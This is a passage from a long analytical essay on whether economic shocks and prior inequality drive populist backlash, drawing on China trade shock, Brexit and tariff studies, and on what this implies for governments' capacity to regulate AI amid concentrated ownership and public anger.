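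Some of that success is to be expected, because hostility to immigrants will predict votes for parties that campaign against immigrants, whatever caused the hostility. Another of the five measures is mistrust of governing bodies, which economic trouble could produce. Guiso, Herrera, Morelli and colleagues (2017) argue in *There is a cultural channel causing people to vote for populism* that economic insecurity lowers trust in parties and hardens attitudes to immigrants, and that these changes affect how people vote. They find that becoming insecure raises a person's chance of voting populist by 14.5 percent of the average, so if one voter in 20 backs populists, the chance goes from 5 percent to about 5.7 percent. It also makes the person 21 percentage points less likely to vote at all, so much of the discontent is not expressed in votes. Inglehart and Norris call the line between economic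 and cultural causes "somewhat artificial".

### How much of the populist vote insecurity explains

The political scientist Yotam Margalit argues in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* (2019) that economic discontent is often a result of unhappiness about social change, which also draws people to populists. He adds that writers on populism tend to confuse whether economic insecurity changed the result of an election with how much of the populist vote it explains. His 2025 essay for Equitable Growth, *Countering right-wing populism*, illustrates the difference with the British referendum on leaving the European Union. The China trade shock moved about 4 percent of the vote, which was enough to decide the result but does not explain the other 48 points of Leave's 52 percent.

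The essay takes its main estimate from a study of 25 countries, which found that a one-standard-deviation rise in economic insecurity made a person 0.3 percentage points more likely to vote populist. With indirect effects included, insecurity accounted for about 7.4 percent of the populist vote. Margalit and his colleagues also found that the economically insecure typically made up 15 to 35 percent of populist voters in ten European countries. Margalit treats such a share as the upper limit on how much of the populist vote insecurity can explain, because an explanation based on insecure people cannot account for voters who are secure.

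Counting economically insecure voters can understate how much economic hardship contributes to populism. A pensioner with a paid-off house, for example, may vote populist because the factory that employed his neighbours has closed, and the count would miss him. Cultural explanations do only somewhat better by the same measure. In France, Poland, the Netherlands and Germany, between 30 and 40 percent of populist voters fit the profile of people who feel that immigration is eroding their culture, or of rural people who resent the cities, compared with 10 to 25 percent of other voters.

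Measuring a cause against the whole populist vote can also understate its contribution to the vote's growth. If a shock added 2 points during the rise that Inglehart and Norris describe, it would explain 15 percent of the final 13.2 percent vote share but a quarter of the 8.1-point increase. Governing capacity may depend on only a few points, since a 4-point swing can decide which party writes a country's AI rules or whether the country stays in an international agreement, even if the cause of that swing explains little about everyone else's motives.

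Status loss may itself come from inequality. Margalit allows that anxiety about social standing could be due partly to labour-market changes and insecure work, and a wide income gap might make it worse. If a machinist in a more equal society loses his job and can find another at 90 percent of his old wage, he keeps his house and his place in the town. If the next job pays 60 percent, as it might in a more unequal society, he may lose both. Inequality would then amplify the effect of the same shock on his status. Mutz's evidence fits this less well, because the groups she describes as threatened are still dominant. AI could also threaten different people. Graduates were less drawn to Trump in 2016 than people without a degree, and their standing often depends on the kinds of skilled work that AI agents now do.

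### Where the three views make different predictions

The rival views give different answers to questions that researchers can put to earlier shocks.

| | Inequality view | Institutional view | Status view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did shocks move votes? | Yes | Yes, where parties and welfare systems neglected the losers | Only by a few points |
| Did prior inequality enlarge the effect? | Yes | No, among countries with equally good institutions | Only if wide gaps make losing a job cost more status |
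| Did money soften it? | Yes | Yes, if it reached the losers reliably | Hardly |

Proof that shocks changed how people voted would count against the strongest form of the status view, but it would not support the inequality view over the institutional one. Those two views differ on whether prior inequality made the effect larger, and testing that requires comparing places that differ in inequality but have similar institutions.

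Evidence about welfare spending is harder to interpret. Margalit expects higher spending to do little about populism, because it does not address immigration or rural decline. If benefits did soften the reaction to a shock, he would be wrong, but the finding would fit both the institutional view and the inequality view, because benefits are an institution and also lower the after-tax Gini. Comparing countries with equally generous benefits would better distinguish these two views. If income inequality before taxes and benefits still predicts a stronger backlash among them, that would support the inequality view. If it does not, the earlier link between inequality and backlash probably reflected the welfare state.

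## The view that power over AI, or public pressure, matters more

The views described so far all assume that governments will keep needing their citizens. Some writers on AI think this need could fade, and that AI would then create such a large inequality of power so quickly that the income gap a society started with would hardly matter. Others expect the AI industry to write its own rules in the next few years unless an angry public stops it.

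### Why governments heed their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also cannot run without human work and thought, so those in charge cannot neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

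A government needs its citizens to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers, police officers and officials. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and those people may refuse an order or side with a coup.

AI weakens each of these needs. If machines do most of the work, the government collects most of its revenue from AI profits and loses little when its people are badly educated. If AI systems watch the population and autonomous weapons replace soldiers, few people are left who could refuse an order. If AI drafts the laws and decides the cases, citizens may no longer understand the rules well enough to object. Elections may continue, but a government that ignores its voters faces weaker consequences.

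Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. The companies that gain can spend their profits lobbying for further automation.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI profits and sharing out the money only moves the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose taxes on wages now provide 60 of every 100 dollars a government raises. A long general strike would soon bankrupt it. If they provide 5 dollars and most households live on public payments, a strike costs the government almost nothing, and it can ruin the strikers by stopping their payments.

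This argument does not depend on the Gini coefficient. Denmark and Brazil would go through the same steps, so *a* would be very large and *c* close to zero in the general equation. Such a state might even decide on rules quickly and enforce them strictly without its citizens' acceptance.

The argument rests on reasoning alone, since the situation it describes has never occurred, and the people in it are oddly passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could provoke serious conflict before the AI itself exists. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion.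 So a lot depends on whether people resist while governments still need them, and a society's existing inequality could well affect how soon they do.

### The analogy with oil states

Rentier states live mainly on income from a natural resource, usually oil, so they have little need of their citizens' taxes. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have a similar effect. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people generate taxes and profits or can threaten those in power. Once AI generates the income, the financial reason to invest in people disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but the government will gain nothing by paying for schools.

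Drago and Laine would also worry that this was happening if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022.

The record of oil states is mixed. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the political damage may have occurred only in certain places or periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s. Resource wealth helped the United States and Canada industrialise, and both stayed democratic.

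Oil wealth does not always leave citizens poor, either. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses the same analogy, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That hardly fits Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had about as much resource income per head, 109 of every 1,000 infants died in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, attribute the difference to rulers spending more on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

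Oil alone cannot explain why Norway and Venezuela fared so differently, because they differed long before either had oil money. When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, and the economist Steinar Holden points out that it also had an honest civil service, reliable courts and a critical press. Venezuela's oil boom began in the 1920s under a dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez, who faced no comparable restraints. Norway saved its oil income in a fund that had grown to more than $1.7 trillion by 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Oil revenue arguably paid for the democracy that Venezuela established in 1958 and later lost.

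Drago and Laine accept this point. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI works like oil, the state of a country's institutions when AI arrives will matter a great deal. Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway with the Congo cannot show whether equality matters as well, because Norway was also richer and had more equal incomes. When they posted *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one reader made a similar objection, that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference.

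One theory of oil does deal with prior inequality, but its prediction is the opposite of the inequality view's. Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* that oil may hinder democracy where inequality is low and foster it where inequality is high. In an unequal country, the rich fear democracy because poor voters will tax them. Suppose voters want public services that cost 30, of which the rich would have to pay 25. If oil brings in 20, the rich pay only 5 and have less reason to back a coup. This effect is weak where the rich have little to protect outside the oil industry, as in Equatorial Guinea, and there oil favours dictatorship, as the blog Abandoned Footnotes explains. In the general equation, *c* would be negative, because prior inequality would soften oil's harm to democracy.

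Dunning's theory probably does not carry over to AI. Oil income usually goes to the state, which can spend it without taxing the rich. AI profits go to shareholders, so a government can share them only by taxing the rich, and that gives the rich more reason to fear democracy. For the effect Dunning describes to occur, the government would need to own a large part of the AI industry.

### Who owns the machines at the start

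Economists have usually expected the accumulation of capital (machines, buildings and other productive things besides labour) to limit the inequality it causes. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich buy more hammers, the return on each one falls and the wages of the people who can use them rise. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would end this. Robots would need nobody to operate them, so each extra robot would stay useful and eventually all income would go to the owners. They argue that without heavy taxes on capital, almost everything would end up with those who were richest when full automation arrived, or with their heirs.

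In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth and well over 90 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, the income Gini would rise to about 75. But cheap houses would gain little from automation while companies would gain a lot, so Trammell and Patel suggest it would be more like 95. The highest income Gini on record is 63, for South Africa in 2014.

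On this view, the starting distribution of capital decides almost everything, and income figures largely miss it. Two households might each have an income of $50,000 a year, one entirely from wages and the other with $10,000 of it from shares. If wages disappeared and income from shares rose fivefold, the first household would have no income and the second would still have $50,000.

In a summary quoted by Drago, Laine wrote that AI that replaces labour makes existing powers "more effective and entrenched". In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues expect AI to intensify existing inequalities of political influence, because organised and well-funded groups have long dominated the channels through which citizens take part in government.

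Suppose a tax on AI profits needs 60 of the 100 votes in a legislature. In a country where the industry can count on 35 members, the tax can pass. If the industry's profits win it another 10 members within five years, the tax can no longer pass, so the country has at most five years to act. In a country where the industry starts with 45 members, the tax cannot pass even at the start. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends for a similar reason that governments legislate in advance, before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer fund them. So even if power over AI matters more, a society's starting inequality still affects its capacity to govern AI, through concentrated ownership and the power to block a tax.

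Trammell and Patel are less pessimistic about politics than about markets. They think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep most of their income as a reward for work. The main obstacle they see is that investors can move capital abroad. They also suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could do damage with AI, though they do not say how a society would arrange this safely.

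### Public anger as a check on the industry

Even a public that still has power must pay attention to use it, and most of the time it does not. *Billionaire Backlash*, by the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, starts from this problem. Companies lobby all the time, while voters seldom think about subjects such as data protection, so the companies usually win. A scandal can change this, because legislators find it embarrassing to side with a company when voters are angry, at least for a while. Prospect describes the book's example of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Campaigners did not get everything they wanted, but they got far more than had seemed possible before Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013.

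Culpepper and Lee also looked at scandals that changed nothing. According to California Review of Books' *Billionaire Backlash*, they concluded that reform needs anger, clear information and a public that already leans towards reform. They also found that corporate scandals often anger people across party lines, which would make that anger valuable in countries where affective polarization blocks most legislation. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper defends this anger as a good populism that strengthens democracy.

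Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, have come to a similar view. The field long preferred to work behind the scenes. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, argues that this left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists and populist politicians are now filling. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US draws on his earlier work on climate policy to warn activists not to trust the industry or let it set the narrative.

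*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay for AI safety readers, argues that public hostility to AI might help even if it never produces a major law. Whistleblowers are more likely to come forward if they expect the public's support. Hostility also pushes companies into promises that activists and regulators can later cite against them. And it raises the risk that an ambitious state official will go after a careless company, so companies may spend more on safety in advance. The essay also argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, and that this favours caution.

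### Anger at the wrong target

Critics of the backlash largely agree that angry voters are better at blocking things than at building them, but they doubt that voters will block the right things. Andy Masley, a writer who is very worried about advanced AI, points to local campaigns against data centres. A company that loses a site in one county usually finds another. Even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one American state would delay AI progress by only about 5 to 10 hours. Developers train the most capable models at perhaps a dozen sites, so a shortage of new data centres would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users.

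Masley's larger worry is that a ban on data centres could draw attention away from safety rules for the models themselves. If voters regard a ban as the toughest policy towards AI companies, a politician can pass one, take the credit and move on. The next politician, who wants safety rules, then seems to be proposing an unnecessary second AI bill. Masley stresses how unsure he is, and allows that the public might get both the ban and the rules.

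Others expect someone to exploit public anger about AI. *Artificial Debates*, a 2026 essay, predicts that an opportunistic political force will build a professional and radical movement around it that has little interest in careful regulation. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, from a company that sells AI courses and so has a stake in the debate, compares AI with nuclear power. It says that oil companies held back the nuclear industry by spending years stoking exaggerated fears of it. If that is right, an industry can turn public anger against the public interest, just as it can capture a legislature.

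The data protection law suggests that public anger is most likely to help when officials have already drafted a law. The European Commission had proposed this one in January 2012, more than a year before the leaks, and the outrage strengthened it. Angry voters with no such draft to support are more likely to settle for blocking what they can.

On this argument, a positive *c* for the populist vote could even mean that inequality helps a country govern AI. Inequality could make the public angrier at AI companies, and that anger could push a reluctant legislature to pass a sound safety law. But inequality could also give the industry more money to lobby against the law.

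### What would favour each side, and which inequality to measure

One could judge whether public anger helps by comparing places where the industry lobbies equally hard but public attention differs. If the attentive places pass rules that bind the leading developers, such as compulsory testing, and keep them after the next election, while the others adopt rules that the industry wrote, that would favour Culpepper and Lee. If the attentive places ban data centres and let the rules on models lapse, Masley's fear is justified.

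The argument about disempowerment has to be judged over a longer period. If governments came to depend on AI profits for revenue and then neglected their citizens at the same rate everywhere, prior inequality would matter little. It would matter if this happened mainly where few people owned shares, or where the industry could veto taxes from the start. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of a country's output AI produces, separately from labour and capital, which would at least show when the change had begun.

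A household income Gini measures little of what matters in these arguments. For Trammell and Patel's argument, the relevant measure is wealth, especially shares in companies that gain from AI. Kulveit, Drago and Laine are concerned with control, so the relevant data are who owns the leading models and the compute (the chips and data centres that run them), and how much of the state's revenue comes from those owners. For the argument about public anger, the relevant gap is in political resources. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, American campaign groups with no spending limit, while employee-led groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets.

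These measures can diverge. A country with a low income Gini might contain one company that owns nearly all its compute. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so their own compute figures would reveal little about how much power a foreign company has over them. Even if studies of imports and robots found that income inequality made no difference, they would not show whether the ownership of AI will, because most households still lived on wages throughout those shocks.

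## What the China trade shock did to politics

Most households live on wages, so the China trade shock reached them mainly through factory jobs. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates that the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the total decline in those years. That loss was modest for such a large labour market, but it fell heavily on places that made textiles, furniture and home electronics, many of them in low-wage parts of the South.

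### Places recovered, but their factory workers did not

For each standard deviation of exposure, a local labour market lost factory jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its working-age population between 2000 and 2019, or about one manufacturing worker in seven. More than a third of manufacturing workers worked in places with a shock at least that large.

Few of the workers moved to other regions or industries, though economists had expected them to. White men in manufacturing, the largest group, became less likely to leave an exposed area than similar workers were to leave other areas. Some people stopped working, but most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly.

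By 2013, the places that lost factory jobs had gained enough jobs outside manufacturing to make up the number, mostly in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus People* that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs accounted for nearly all of this recovery. The population grew faster than employment, so the share of people with a job was still depressed in 2019. About two thirds of the job growth was in the bottom third of the earnings scale.

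A furniture worker who was 45 in 2000 might therefore have spent the next two decades earning less than he expected in a town where employers were hiring again, but for different work and different people. Among workers aged 40 to 64 in exposed places, the share who were white, American-born men without a degree fell by 8 percentage points. He would have lost both income and standing, so the case fits the status view of populism about as well as the economic ones.

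### Linking imports to votes

Since the late 1970s, the two parties in Congress have moved apart and American incomes have become more unequal. Many people have guessed that rising inequality caused the polarization, but the correlation alone does not show whether they are right. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) therefore asked whether politics changed more in the places that the China trade shock hit hardest than in other places.

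They used the same instrument and the same kind of shift-share measure as the research on jobs, with local employment shares from 2000. But they expressed the growth in each industry's Chinese imports between 2002 and 2010 as a percentage of what Americans spent on that industry's goods in 1991. The average rise was 0.71 percentage points. They also compared places with the same share of manufacturing jobs, similar populations and similar past votes.

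Congressional districts cut across labour markets, so the researchers divided the mainland United States into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district. They assigned each piece the trade exposure of its labour market and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population. Almost every state redrew its districts between the 2010 and 2012 elections. To avoid mistaking a new boundary for a change in voters' preferences, the researchers left out the change between those two elections wherever boundaries had moved.

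The researchers used Nielsen television ratings from about 100,000 households, official election returns by county, and a database of campaign donations. The database scores donors by the candidates they support, so the National Rifle Association scores far to the right and a public-sector union far to the left. The researchers sorted donors into left, middle and right groups, each of which had supplied a third of the money in 2002.

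The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The last column gives each result's level of statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a result significant at the 5 percent level less than one time in 20.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | 5 percent |
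| Donations from the left group | 2002–2010 | +35 percent | 5 percent |
| Donations from the middle group | 2002–2010 | +12 percent | Not significant |
| Donations from the right group | 2002–2010 | +23 percent | 10 percent |
| Turnout in House elections | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 5 percent |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | Not significant |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points | 5 percent |
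| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–2010 | +14.6 points | 10 percent |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 points | 10 percent |

In places exposed to the trade shock, Fox News, which openly favours Republicans, took viewers from its more left-leaning rivals, MSNBC and CNN, while total cable news viewing did not rise. The shift was largest among white households, and no other group made a matching shift to the left. Donations did polarize, since money from both ends of the political spectrum grew while money from the middle hardly changed.

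Republicans won more House seats with slightly fewer votes, apparently because they lost votes in safe districts and gained them in competitive ones. If the Republican share falls from 70 to 64 percent in a safe district and rises from 48 to 52 percent in a competitive one of the same size, the party loses votes overall but gains a seat. Autor and colleagues found this pattern when they separated the 179 competitive districts from the safe ones, although none of the separate estimates is precise. Exposure also made narrow Republican wins more likely and landslides less likely, which fits this pattern.

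In this study, a conservative Republican is one whose donors place them in the more conservative half of the party's House members as of 2002. Moderate Democrats suffered more than half of the losses that matched these candidates' gains by 2010, and 86 percent by 2016.

### What the estimate means in votes

Autor and colleagues estimate that each percentage point of trade exposure added 1.71 points to the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote between 2000 and 2016. Counties at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure differ by 0.58 percentage points, which implies a difference of 0.99 points in the Republican share. If 100,000 people in the more exposed county vote for one of the two main candidates, about 990 more of them vote for Trump, and 990 fewer for Clinton, than if the county's exposure had been at the 25th percentile. This changes the margin between the candidates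 by about 1,980 votes.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 2,000 switched votes. Even at the upper end, very few people in the county changed sides because of Chinese imports.

A small shift in votes can decide a close election. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 10,700 votes out of some 4.5 million cast for the two main candidates, so 5,400 Trump voters switching to Clinton would have reversed the result. Autor and colleagues calculated that a trade shock half as large would have given Clinton Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. The calculation assumes that the shock affected the election only by changing how local people voted, and not, for example, by changing who was already in Congress.

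### The split by race and by party

Exposure to the trade shock helped conservative Republicans in counties where most adults of voting age were non-Hispanic whites, and liberal Democrats in the other counties. Between 2002 and 2016, a liberal Democrat's chance of holding the seat rose by 21.5 percentage points more in the more exposed places, and a moderate Democrat's chance fell by almost the same amount. Republicans gained overall because white-majority counties made up 3,491 of the 3,772 pieces, and because liberal Democrats mostly replaced other Democrats.

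An earlier version of the paper, which scored politicians by their votes in Congress, also split districts by the party that held them at the start. Autor and colleagues found that trade-exposed Republican districts became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, and trade-exposed Democratic districts a liberal Democrat, in both cases at the expense of moderates.

Autor and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that lost jobs raise demand for public benefits and cut local tax revenue, so groups compete harder for what is left and back the politicians they see as their champions. The second is that hardship may lead people to identify less with their class and more with their ethnic group or nation. In a model of this kind by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, the losers from trade come to want more protection from imports but less redistribution. If so,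 a shock can weaken demand for compensation among those who most need it. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The racial split is an example of a prior condition changing the effect of a shock, which *c* measures in the general equation. But the condition here is a county's racial make-up, and Autor and colleagues did not test whether the effect was larger in counties with wider income gaps. The split is also based on only a few places, and they warn that dividing the data further raises the risk of false positives. They describe their overall case as "strong though not definitive evidence" of an ideological realignment. That seems right, since the results mostly point the same way across television, donations and elections, but several only just pass the usual tests of statistical significance.

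### Democrats gained first

Other economists found that the shock initially helped Democrats. Che, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, measured exposure differently, by how much a 2000 US law granting China permanent normal trade relations opened each area to Chinese competition. Over 25 years of elections, voters in the most exposed areas moved towards the Democrats after 2000, compared with the 1990s. The gain faded after 2010, when the Tea Party, a movement of conservative activists, rose within the Republican Party. A 2016 version of the paper also found that exposed counties had higher turnout and were more likely to have a Democratic representative.

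The two teams agree on more than their headline findings suggest. Both found higher turnout, and Autor and colleagues also found a small, imprecise fall in the Republican share of the House vote. They differ on which party won seats, where Autor and colleagues found no effect through 2008 and a Republican advantage from 2010 onwards.

Voting in Congress helps to explain the change. Che and colleagues report that House Democrats voted much like Republicans on trade bills in the 1990s, supported protection more often in the 2000s, and then converged with Republicans again in the 2010s. Voters in exposed places may have favoured whichever party offered to shield them from Chinese goods. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, cited by Autor and colleagues, found that import competition made House members more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect was the same size in safe Democratic and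 safe Republican seats, and about twice as large in competitive seats.

Politicians seem to have driven much of the backlash in other countries too. Walter (2021), in *The Backlash Against Globalization*, a review of research on several countries, concludes that public opinion did not swing strongly against globalization, but that parties and politicians made it a political issue and sceptics gained influence. So the effect of a shock on votes, the number *a*, is not fixed by the shock itself. An economist estimating it might have found a Democratic gain in 2006 and a Republican gain in 2016.

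Critics have also questioned the size of the underlying job losses. AEI, an American think tank, criticizes *The China Syndrome* for pooling the 1990s with the years of the shock and assuming that imports had the same effect in both. Jonathan Rothwell separated the periods and found effects smaller than the original estimate, by 21 percent for 2000–2007 and 63 percent for the 1990s. Jakubik and Stolzenburg at first confirmed the lower figure for 2000–2007, but their published paper, which used somewhat different data, found an effect a third larger than the original. The research on elections measures exposure only after 2000, so the criticism of pooling does not apply to it.

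Comparing towns reveals only the differences between them. If the China trade shock had moved voters by 2 points in every town, through national news or a candidate's speeches, the comparison would have shown no effect.

### Europe

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig used the same approach in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018) to study elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured each region's exposure to Chinese imports by its past mix of industries and used Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. More exposed regions gave more votes to nationalist, isolationist and radical-right parties, and their electorates as a whole moved to the right. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), they found that more exposed British regions voted more heavily to leave the European Union. Margalit puts this effect at about 4 percent of the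 vote.

Colantone and Stanig also looked at individual voters and found that those in exposed regions shifted whether or not their own jobs were at risk. This suggests they were responding to the state of the region and not only to their own finances. It is also evidence that Margalit's upper limit on the role of insecurity is too low, because it leaves out secure people who vote on their neighbours' losses. In the British data, the number of immigrants in a region did not predict the Leave vote, except for immigrants from countries that had recently joined the EU.

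These results need some caution, because the findings of a well-known study of Chinese imports and European elections became statistically insignificant when Park reworked it. But studies of single countries, including France, Germany and Italy, have also linked Chinese competition to gains for the right. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, define the backlash as a shift by voters and parties towards protection and isolation, with real effects on policy. *The Backlash of Globalization*, an earlier review by the same three economists, concludes that trade was a significant cause, but that technological change, cuts in public spending after financial crises, immigration and cultural worries also mattered.

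*The Populist Backlash Against Globalization* (Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies that tried to identify a causal effect of economic insecurity on populism, whether the insecurity came from trade or something else. All 36 reported a significant effect. Economic insecurity typically explained about a third of recent surges in populism.

A third is far more than the 7.4 percent Margalit cites, mainly because it is a share of the recent growth in the populist vote, not of the whole vote.

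But the figure of a third is probably too high. Scheiring and colleagues found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with weak or null results are missing from the record. The link between insecurity and populism survived their correction. *Does economic hardship really explain populism?*, a critical commentary, argues that the meta-analysis of 144 estimates confirms the popular story only on a superficial reading. The evidence supports the claim that economic shocks cause some populism, but it is much weaker on how much they cause. The meta-analysis was also not designed to test whether unequal societies react more strongly.

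### How long politics took to react

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. Most of the growth in its exports to the United States had occurred by 2008. Some political effects in the United States appeared sooner than others.

Television viewing and donations changed first. About four fifths of the long-run effect on Fox News's audience had appeared by 2008. The effect on donations from the left group was small in 2004 and 2006 and roughly doubled in 2008, when the effect on donations from the right group also became clear. The effect on presidential votes was already 0.9 points in 2008, compared with 1.0 in 2016.

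The effect on seats in Congress took about ten years from the start of the job losses to appear. Exposed districts were no more likely to elect a Republican in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The change came all at once in the 2010 midterms, when 16 percent of districts switched party, compared with 7 percent in 2008. Discontent may have changed who won seats only once unemployment was high after the financial crisis and an organised movement was ready to challenge moderates.

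Exposed places' extra tendency to elect Republicans also outlasted the local slump. It was about as strong in 2016 as in 2010, even though the number of jobs there had recovered by 2013. The original factory workers never recovered, which makes this persistence less surprising.

National policy came last. In 2018, 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about a decade after the import surge had ended, the United States sharply raised its tariffs on Chinese goods. If a government took as long to respond to AI, most displaced workers would have found other work or given up looking by the time it wrote its main policy for them.

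### What the backlash produced

Between 2018 and 2019 the average American tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1 to 21 percent. China raised its own average tariff on American goods from 8 to 21.8 percent, and the American government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports. President Trump said the tariffs would bring manufacturing back. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) compared local labour markets that had more tariff protection with those that had less, and followed them through 2023, long enough for firms to adjust.

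The jobs did not return. The tariffs, the retaliation and the farm payments together raised employment in the average place by an estimated 6 jobs per 10,000 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Imports from the targeted countries fell and protected industries' dollar sales rose. But at least half of that increase came from higher prices, and the firms raised their spending on machinery by much more than their payrolls. Retaliation reduced employment in farming areas in 2018 and 2019, but that loss later faded.

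Residents of areas protected by Trump's tariffs were more likely to support them, even after allowing for how their area had voted in 2016, and became less likely to call themselves Democrats. In the average area, protection raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 and 2024 elections. Retaliation and farm payments did little to change this overall effect. Autor and colleagues estimate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 but would still have won the election, because he would have carried Pennsylvania by roughly 4,000 votes.

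The timing of the political gain is less clear. Other researchers found that retaliatory tariffs contributed to sizable Republican losses in the 2018 midterm elections, which took place before the largest tariff increases. Autor and colleagues attribute part of the difference in findings to their finer breakdown of industries and their inclusion of the 2019 tariffs.

Voters do not seem to have been misled about their own finances. People in protected areas were no more likely than others to say their household income had improved. In a national poll in August 2019, 80 percent of Republican voters supported the tariffs, while 60 percent said American consumers were paying for them and 37 percent said the tariffs hurt the United States more than China. Autor and colleagues infer that voters were rewarding a president for confronting China on their behalf, which favours the status view.

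The tariffs also show that a policy can win acceptance without working. The workers they were meant to help gained almost nothing, yet many voters in the affected places approved of them. The tariffs came late, but the government enforced them, and they changed little under President Biden. Once it had decided to act, the United States did moderately well or better on three of the four parts of governing capacity. It did badly on the fourth, agreement with other states, since China and several allies retaliated.

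The study's estimated gain for Trump was 1.07 points in places where the earlier China trade shock had been above the median and 0.46 points elsewhere. The harder-hit places also received more protection, with an average exposure to the new tariffs of 0.075 on the study's scale, against 0.032 elsewhere. Both the gain and the exposure were 2.3 times as large in those places, which is what one would expect if voters everywhere responded equally to each unit of protection. Autor and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign that voters responded most strongly where past losses were deepest, but it is not evidence of amplification, in which past losses make voters respond more strongly to the same policy.

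## What industrial robots did to politics

Industrial robots, like Chinese imports, contributed to the loss of factory jobs in these years. The number of industrial robots in North America, Europe and Asia rose fivefold between 1993 and 2015. These machines work without an operator, and engineers can reprogram them for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. Robots are a closer precedent for AI than imports are, because the work stays in the country and a machine does it. They also spread through countries with very different labour laws, so economists can ask whether institutions changed the effect of the same technology.

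### The same machines in the United States and Germany

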